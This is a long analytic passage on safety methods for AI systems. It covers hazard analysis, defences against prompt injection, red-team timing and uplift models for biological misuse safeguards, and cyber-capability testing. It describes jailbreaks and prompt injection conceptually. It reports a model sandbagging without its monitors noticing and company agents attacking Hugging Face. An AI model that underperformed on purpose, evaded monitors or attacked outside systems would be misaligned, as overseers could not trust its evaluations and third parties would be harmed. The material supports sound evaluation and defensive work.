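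Simplifying the scales does not help. Quality Digest describes a company that replaced them with four values, 1, 3, 6 and 9. This gave 64 possible combinations of ranks but only 16 possible products, so many different problems shared a score. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* calls the method "seriously flawed". The engineering website Accendo Reliability advises teams to first deal with every failure ranked 9 or 10 for severity, then rank the rest by priority number or with a table of action priorities. This would put the tax records ahead of the phone number.

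A better ranking still covers only the failures the team has listed. An FMEA team could list "the model follows an instruction in an email", but a search for faulty parts can easily miss it because a model that follows instructions is doing what it was built to do. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. However, they helped develop STPA, and the comparisons they cite include presentations at STPA workshops. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items to produce and maintain in STPA can grow exponentially.

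### Filters and user confirmation

The most obvious safeguard against prompt injection is a filter, usually a second model or a set of patterns that screens incoming text or the agent's planned actions. A filter can stop crude attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of 100 will get through about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers can do better because they learn from each failure, and filters have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Filters also sometimes block harmless messages, which at the accountancy firm could include a client's question about a deadline.

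User confirmation lets a person stop a harmful action before the agent takes it. This works only if she reads what she approves, and Doshi and colleagues note that frequent requests cause habituation and fatigue. An office manager who approves 80 routine emails a day is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

They suggest asking for confirmation only when a decision could lead to a real loss, for example when an email is going to outsiders but not when it is internal. This would reduce the number of requests, but it would not have stopped the leak in their example, where the medical appointment went to colleagues. The firm would have to use its list of losses to decide when to ask, and the recipient's address is only a rough guide to what the email could reveal.

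### Designs that keep incoming text from choosing actions

A more reliable way to meet the constraint on incoming text is to have the agent decide what to do before it reads any. CaMeL, a design that researchers published in 2025, works roughly like this. Suppose the office manager asks for the newest invoice from a supplier, Northgate, to go to her colleague Priya:

1. A planning model sees only this request and turns it into a short program: find Northgate's newest message, take out the invoice and send it to Priya's address in the firm's directory.
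2. A second model, which has no tools, reads Northgate's message and picks out the invoice.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the firm's rules before it sends anything.

Instructions hidden in Northgate's message cannot add a step or a recipient, because the plan was complete before any model read the message. They might still cause the second model to pick the wrong document or misreport an amount. The design protects the choice of action, so the firm would need another check on the content.

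It also makes the agent less flexible. If the office manager says "do whatever Priya asks in her last email", the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the email, so the manager has to describe the task herself or approve each action. Other agent design patterns from 2025 also give up flexibility for security. In the strictest pattern, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. An agent built this way could send a client a standard acknowledgement but could not answer the client's question.

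Neither kind of plan deals with a leak that involves no attacker. Doshi and colleagues address such leaks with information-flow control, in which software labels data and blocks any transfer the labels forbid. They apply an adapted form of STPA to their calendar agent, which can list events, change them and send email. The analysis produces two requirements: notices must leave out private information unless the user authorises its disclosure, and everyone attending an event must promptly hear of a change.

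They then turn the requirements into rules precise enough for software to check. An event's details must be kept private from anyone not attending it, and information derived from private data stays at least as private. Each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every other attendee. Separate software would inspect each tool call before it ran. It would block forbidden transfers, require the emails to attendees, let safe actions through and ask the user about the rest.

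The accountancy firm could adopt a similar rule that each email is private to the people on its thread. The mail system would then stop a client's tax records from reaching a stranger, whether through an attack or a mistake. But a summary of 20 clients' threads could go only to someone on all 20, and the agent would need permission to forward a client's letter to the tax office. The strictest policy Doshi and colleagues mention for the calendar agent forbids it from sending any email after it has listed the events. This would protect privacy but probably block most of the notices the agent is there to send.

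The labels can also be wrong. Doshi and colleagues want to extend the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, so that every tool must be labeled with what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on labels for its own tools, but it would need a way to verify labels from outside suppliers.

So far, they have tested the idea only in a formal model written in Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic. The Alloy analyser searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were absent, but found no leak when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule an event and tell the participants. This is good evidence that the rules don't contradict one another and still allow useful work. But the model contains no real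 language model, users or attackers, so it can't measure how many attacks the rules would stop or how many tasks they would prevent. They have yet to build the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

### Tests of STPA on AI systems

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasts but described no systematic way to identify hazards. He applied STPA to one published scenario and found technical, human and organisational causes that he thinks an unstructured analysis might miss.

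The test was small. Mylius worked from a published description instead of a company's real system, and no second team analysed the same scenario by another method. He does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He recommends that one or two people at an AI company pilot STPA, compare the results with the company's existing list of risks and record the cost. He cites a pilot at Google to show that this need not be expensive. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in Google's services. Catching those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The Google pilot concerned reliability, and the account of it was co-written by Thomas, who also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

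Mylius also expects language models to take over some of the work, since STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses them this way. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for every controller, command and type of unsafe command, and a language model must fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a category, although it can still fill one in badly. On three conventional systems, including an infusion pump, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe commands per system and GPT-4o listed 45. There was no reliable list to compare these with, so the longer output could be more thorough or just more repetitive.

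The tool itself could cause harm, for example by inventing a safety standard or by following instructions hidden in the description of the system it is analysing. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 principles for how the tool should conduct an analysis. They also applied STPA to tools of this kind to derive eight governing principles, on matters such as keeping logs and resisting prompt injection. They then had the tool analyse its own design. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the combined results covered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight governing principles. With a weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they covered 12 analysis principles and three governing principles.

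The stronger pair of models also analysed a code-review assistant whose description did not mention prompt injection, and still concluded that it should treat outsiders' code as untrusted. This is weaker support for STPA than it seems, because recent models have probably been trained on a lot of text about prompt injection and might have raised it without STPA. The scoring was also lenient towards the tool principles, because it looked for key words and was designed to accept false matches rather than miss real ones.

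In a separate test of behaviour, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests intended to provoke mistakes such as made-up citations, and scored each response from 0 to 2. Adding the 21 tool principles to the model's instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest produced an average of 1.05. Adding the eight governing principles made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because single replies do not involve logs or version records. The result supports specific instructions over generic ones, but the same team wrote the principles, the requests and the scoring guide.

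Tetteh and colleagues report that one earlier finding failed to replicate. In a first run, the tool's analysis of itself covered more of the eight governing principles as its instructions became more complete. When they repeated the experiment with the weaker pair of models and fixed settings, the analysis covered six principles when the instructions included none of them, and only three when the instructions included all eight. They also say that the most important check, independent scoring of the tool's analyses by practising safety engineers, has not yet been done.

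## Biological misuse: from red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Unlike a prompt injection, in which a stranger attacks the user, misuse is an attack by the user. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and, when it refuses, try a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make the model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

Developers pay red teams to look for jailbreaks. Red teams usually report how many attacks succeeded or how many hours they took, but a company can't tell from either figure whether it can release the model. Fifty hours of work might deter nearly everyone, or it might seem worthwhile to someone who expects the model to save them a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use red-team hours to estimate the harm its model adds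 each year, and build a safety case on that estimate. Several of Clymer's co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

The example follows the five steps in *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, which the AI Security Institute published in February 2025. A developer first states whom and what its safeguards must stop, and then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover testing before and after release, and in the fifth the developer argues that all of this is enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute's summary of the example, explains that the example adds a threshold on some measure of the safeguards, so that a test result can settle whether to release a model.

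### The novice and the obstacles

In the threat model (the description of who might cause the harm, and how), a novice with little or no relevant experience works alone with less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Clymer and colleagues leave the type of harm open so that developers can adapt the method, though parts of their argument refer to novices who want to develop pathogens.

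Tests have already shown that the model would give such a person real help if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore cannot argue that the model lacks the ability, and has to show that the safeguards keep the help out of reach. It has six:

- It trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Classifiers, which are models that screen text, check every request and every answer and block the harmful ones.
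- Users have to prove who they are, so a banned user cannot easily come back.
- Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a ban, and in the worst cases a report to the authorities.
- The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.
- It retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found.

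### Timing the red team

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Each red-team member then tries to get the guarded model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

Red-team hours are useful only if the testers are at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the novices. Clymer and colleagues give testers every advantage a novice would have and a few more. Testers can start with the easiest requests, resubmit answers until one passes, search the internet, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks. The developer hires them for their record of defeating safeguards and pays a bonus for success. They own no shares in the company, because a shareholder would gain from a test that allowed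 the release.

The developer tests account bans separately because, if it really banned its testers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts and less of it looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, it only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Suppose a tester fulfils ten requests in 40 hours and would have lost her account three times. If a new account takes eight hours to get, her total becomes 64 hours. Experts adjust the added time to account for methods, such as identity theft, that a red team cannot legally try.

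Testing safeguards one at a time makes it easier to locate a weakness, but testing them together can reveal vulnerabilities that arise between parts that each work properly, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. For instance, a time penalty may not reproduce how someone behaves after losing an account.

The developer also has to adjust the daily retraining for the test. Testers have many requests ready, so one who found a jailbreak that worked on all of them could get them all answered before the next retraining. The experts assume that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests as well as every 24 hours.

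### The uplift model

Uplift is the extra risk that exists because people have access to the model. Clymer and colleagues calculate it by comparing the world with the guarded model to a world without it:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Here $U$ is the uplift, $R_{\text{post}}$ is the expected damage per year with the guarded model available, and $R_{\text{none}}$ is the expected damage per year with no AI assistant. Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

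$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

- $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year.
- $D$ is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- $T$ is the time a novice puts into an attempt, which varies from person to person, and $f_T(t)$ is its probability density, which describes how common short and long attempts are.
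- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ is the probability that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds without an AI assistant, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the same probability with the guarded model.

The red team's hours enter through one more equation, which derives the guarded curve from the unguarded one:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

- $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the probability of success with the unguarded model.
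- $r$ is the number of requests the novice has made so far.
- $Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded model, so $r/Q$ is the time that $r$ requests take.
- $E(r)$ is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for those $r$ requests.

In words, safeguards delay the novice by $E(r)$ and change nothing else. A novice who makes two requests a day reaches the sixtieth on day 30. If getting past the safeguards 60 times adds 30 days, this novice has the same chance of success on day 60 as a novice facing no safeguards has on day 30. $E(r)$ varies between testers, so the full model uses a distribution, but a single value is enough to show how the calculation works.

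Only $E(r)$ comes from the red team. Experts estimate everything else, with some help from capability tests for $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$.

### A worked example

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and the safeguards double the time an attempt needs. All the figures below are invented.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
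|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 6 months | 20% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.040** | **0.165** | **0.077** |

The first total is 10 × (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.01), or one success in 25 years. The last column shows the doubling, since six months with the guarded model give the same 2% as three months with the unguarded one.

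The unguarded model adds 0.125 successes a year (0.165 − 0.040) and the guarded model adds 0.037, so the safeguards remove about 70% of the uplift. If each success kills an average of 1,000 people, the guarded model adds 37 expected deaths a year. A developer whose threshold was 50 added deaths a year would release it.

That decision depends on several assumptions, including that the number of attempts stays fixed. More people might try if they hear that a chatbot can help. If attempts rose from 10 to 15, the guarded model would lead to about 0.116 successes a year, and its uplift would double to 0.076, or 76 expected deaths. The safeguards would still remove 64% of what the unguarded model would add, so a developer that looked only at the percentage would hardly notice the change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates uplift for cyberattacks, counts extra attempts as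 a fraction of the existing number and gives them a separate success rate, since AI may draw in unskilled people whose attacks mostly fail.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, although one person can post a jailbreak that a hundred others use. If half the novices got a jailbreak this way without any effort, expected successes would rise to 0.121 and the safeguards would remove only 35% of the uplift, even though the red team's hours would be unchanged.

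Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. An assistant that made a successful attack deadlier would raise $D$, which the equations hold constant. The estimate also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model refuses them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and say that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They also warn that doing so too often raises false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily.

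### Keeping watch after release

Far more people will attack a model after its release than any red team can include, so an estimate from before the release soon goes out of date. The imaginary developer commits itself to three policies:

1. It tests the model and its safeguards before release, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It keeps the red team working for as long as the model is in use, and lets testers use whatever jailbreaks appear online or on black markets.
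3. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards within a month, or restricts access if that fails.

The one-month figure is arbitrary, so Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to test whether it would be short enough. Novices begin attempts at random times, and one day a universal jailbreak appears, a method that works on nearly any request. From then on, each novice continues from the point they had reached, progressing as fast as the unguarded model allows. With the example settings, the yearly risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, which would leave the developer two months to spare. The risk took that long to cross the threshold because the simulated novices need a long time to do any harm.

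### The safety case as a tree of claims

Clymer and colleagues then assemble the evidence into a tree. In outline, it runs:

- The AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above the threshold.
  - A. It could do so only by helping novices along one known route. *Evidence: experts' reading of the capability tests.*
  - B. With the safeguards and the three policies in place, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
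    - B1. The developer acts within a month of seeing the risk rise. *Evidence: the written policies.*
    - B2. The tests do not understate the risk over the next month.
      - The requests resemble what novices would ask. *Evidence: expert judgement.*
      - The testers are more skilled than novices and have good reason to try hard. *Evidence: how the developer hires and pays them.*
      - The model behaves in tests as it does in use. *Evidence: current models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably.*
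      - The time added for bans is not too long. *Evidence: the separate ban test, plus expert judgement.*
      - The uplift model and the simulation err on the side of caution. *Evidence: expert judgement.*
    - B3. The current estimate is below the threshold. *Evidence: the output of the uplift model.*
  - C. The safeguards stay in place. *Evidence: the developer's commitments, and the lack of any outsider likely to remove them.*

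The claim about faking good behaviour rests on what models could do in 2025, so a developer would have to establish it again for each more capable model. In the hospital's safety case, most claims came with a count, such as 3,000 swapped answers that the dose check had stopped. Here the only direct measurements are the red team's hours and the ban test. Only expert judgement supports the request set and the caution built into the uplift model, and a mistake in either could outweigh any amount of careful red-teaming. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally better than having no model.

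### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced the same decision in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and chose not to quantify the risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches certain capability thresholds, or if Anthropic has not yet shown that the model is far enough below them. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

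Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed this threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the next tier of protection, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and reserved the right to withdraw it if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. Readers of a safety case make a similar presumption, treating a system as dangerous until shown otherwise.

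The main new safeguard was a set of constitutional classifiers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, allowed but close to the threat, and plainly allowed. Anthropic used a language model to generate examples of each, then trained the classifiers on them to block prohibited uses and allow the rest. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

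The safeguards are narrow because of the threat model. The experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger came from projects lasting weeks or months, in which a novice would need to consult the model dozens of times. A jailbreak that extracts a single fact would be of little use in such a project, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It also expected a narrow block to attract fewer attackers, since few people want what it withholds. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

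Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company did not estimate the risk because, without real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks, it saw no sound basis for a figure. Instead, it set a qualitative goal of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. This avoids false precision, but outsiders cannot easily tell what result would count as failure. The public version also omits the details of the threat models, to avoid encouraging attempts, so readers cannot check that the obstacles are on the right paths.

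### What the red-teaming showed

The report includes red-team hours from a public challenge, in which Anthropic asked people to get a model behind an early version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

In the uplift model, 50 hours would be a small obstacle. If the novices in the worked example work full time on their attempts and spend those 50 hours only once, and if the success rate rises linearly between the values in the table, there would be about 0.146 successes a year with the guarded model. The safeguards would then remove roughly 15% of the uplift instead of 70%.

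This understates how well the classifiers work, because the average covers only the four people who finished. The other 335 got past the first question but never completed the set, and most novices would presumably be less skilled than the people who enter such contests. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers also contained less detail than the unguarded model's, though partly because testers moved on once they had passed. But the average does suggest that the protection comes mainly from how few people can find a universal jailbreak, so it is important that those few don't share it.

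Anthropic defends against shared jailbreaks by responding quickly. It offers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, pays firms to watch forums and black markets, and retrains its classifiers when it learns of a new method. To test the retraining, it split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour, although deploying one can take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

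The classifiers that Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3% of a collection of jailbreaks that had drawn substantial detail out of a previous version, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. Because this test replayed old attacks, it cannot show how well the classifiers would hold up against someone who studies them and adapts. The production classifiers were also smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false alarms, so Anthropic warns that they may be less robust than the challenge results suggest. Its bug bounty and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company says it has fixes.

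Anthropic concludes that a highly effective public jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the closest it comes to a quantitative claim, and it is useful because someone could later check it against a log of jailbreaks and their fix dates.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its chapter on Risk Reports includes provisions for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Greenblatt and Clymer preferred this type of document to published safety cases. A reviewer with access to the threat models could examine the part of the 2025 argument that the public could not.

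### A laboratory trial with novices

The difference between $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ is how much an unguarded model helps a novice. For years, the evidence on this came mostly from written tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instructors on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

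The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the comparison is close to the one the uplift model requires. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

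The trial's finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the range, a ratio of 2.62, is more informative. It is well below the ratio of about four that the worked example uses for the unguarded model. Before any safeguards, AI would add 0.016 successes a year at a ratio of 1.4 and 0.065 at a ratio of 2.62, which is about half the 0.125 in the example.

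Neither ratio should go straight into a safety case. The trial measured separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, whereas a real attempt would also involve finding materials and putting the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could increase the effect. The participants were not expert users of AI. Two in five of those with AI access never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

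The trial is also a rare test of expert predictions. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. The prediction for people with AI was about five times too high. However, growing cells without a teacher was easier than the researchers had expected, and more than half managed it with the internet alone.

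Guesses like these go into $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes asking several experts, recording how unsure each one is, and running many simulations to get a range of risks instead of a single figure. If the range is wide, a developer would at least know not to rely on an estimate just below its threshold. The method would not correct a mistake that most of the experts share, and many of them seem to have shared one here. Only more trials could do that, but this one took eight weeks of laboratory time, and developers were already replacing the tested models before it ended.

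### Fast harms and many routes

Both the imaginary developer and Anthropic rely on the attacker needing a long time, because a response that takes a month comes too late to prevent damage done in a week. Clymer and colleagues say that their safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave fast harms as an open problem.

A slow project may also need only a short burst of help. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a good plan from a model in a brief session, then spend months carrying it out alone. It thinks sustained advice would be far more useful but says it cannot be confident about this, and it has provisionally left short sessions out of its main analysis. If it is wrong, one day in ten with a working public jailbreak is a lot, because a three-month attempt would include about nine such days and one might be enough. The imaginary developer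 has the same problem with its limit of three useful answers a day, because a novice who found a universal jailbreak could save 60 answers in an afternoon and read them later.

The other difficulty is that a set of test requests can cover only the routes someone has thought of. For a type of harm with many routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get answered or especially close to innocent ones. If the red team can't get those past the safeguards, it probably can't get the others past either. This shortcut is reasonable for a safeguard that covers the whole field, such as refusal training, but it works less well for narrow classifiers, which may reliably block one type of weapon and miss another. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against approaches it didn't focus on.

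Measures outside the model can help with both problems. Clymer and colleagues leave these measures out of their example but show where they would enter the equations, by reducing the damage from a successful attack or the chance of success with or without AI. Such measures tend to be specific to one type of harm, but they work regardless of which jailbreak the attacker has or how quickly they used it. In the worked example, halving $D$ would cut expected deaths in the case with 15 attempts from 76 a year to 38, which is back under the threshold, without changing the model or its safeguards.

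## Cyber capability: when "the model cannot do it" stopped being true

The developer in the biological safety case knew that its model could help a novice, so it had to show that its safeguards worked. Until recently, developers could simply argue that a model was not good enough at hacking to add much risk of cyberattacks. This inability argument, if correct, holds even with every safeguard removed, so nobody has to test the refusals or the filters.

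In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument about cyberattacks step by step. Four of the seven researchers worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). They thought developers were already relying on such arguments, explicitly or not, and wanted the reasoning written down so that others could find its faults.

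### From an attacker to a test score

The template works down from a broad claim to a test result:

1. The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. It chooses proxy tasks that predict success at the real thing. The template uses capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string.
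4. It runs the tests and shows that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

The developer can start with the easiest risk models, because a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works only for familiar kinds of attack. Nobody can write a test for an attack that does not exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

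The weakest step in the argument is using test scores as evidence about real attacks. A developer under pressure to release might choose exercises its model is bad at. Even well-chosen exercises can understate a model's ability if they score each skill separately, because an attacker would combine those skills.

The testers may also fail to draw out everything the model can do. Someone who types in a few prompts will see less of its ability than an attacker who gives it a web browser, software for working through long tasks, and extra training on examples. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their methods until more effort brings little gain, and to set a cautious pass mark in case they have missed something. Testers can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and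 a real attacker can keep trying.

A model could also sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought then-current models were very unlikely to be capable of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that when testers pushed Astra, the company's newest model, to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Developers can no longer treat sandbagging as hypothetical, although this result is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted.

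### AISI's simulated networks

A real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems.

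A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. A safety case based on the April tests would have been out of date by May, even though the model still had the same name.

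The ranges are easier than most real targets. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks and that its ability against well-defended ones is unknown.

That is still enough to defeat the argument in the 2024 template, which begins with the easiest attacks. A developer could instead claim only that its model cannot break into a well-defended bank, but it would need harder tests to support this, and it would be conceding that the model poses a risk to everyone with weaker defences.

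AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, which would mean roughly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the figures for the newest models are very uncertain.

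AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to keep its scores comparable over time. It says the limit understates what the models can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but a developer that used the same scores to prove that a model cannot do something would be making the mistake the template warns about.

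### From High to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do when an inability argument fails. It covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cyber capability it has two levels:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Security controls on the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
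| Critical | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what would be sufficient |

For each way the harm could happen, OpenAI selects safeguards, a method of testing them and a standard they must meet. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to accept the residual risk, but the board can reverse the decision. Unlike a Ministry of Defence contractor, OpenAI itself decides whether its product's risk is acceptable, even though most of that risk falls on other people.

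OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

By then, OpenAI had retired the CTF challenges it used to test for High, because recent models solved so many of them that the scores no longer distinguished one model from another. Astra scored 100% on a newer public benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the flaws. The company therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed after that data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

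In another test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra widely used, well-protected software and a goal, and supervised it without offering ideas. It compromised an operating system within 12 hours and a browser in 29. The experts then noticed that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the public version too, which took another 12 hours.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still chose the higher level, which was reasonable because a few failures in one laboratory don't prove that a model lacks an ability it has shown in another.

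OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with the rule on halting development. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and held back some training after a separate incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, but it continued smaller-scale work. Whether this broke the rule depends on when OpenAI had specified safeguards sufficient for the Critical level. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to extend the framework. It seems to have decided at least part of the standard after it already had the model, when strict requirements would have set back its work the most.

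### Why biological safeguards do not transfer

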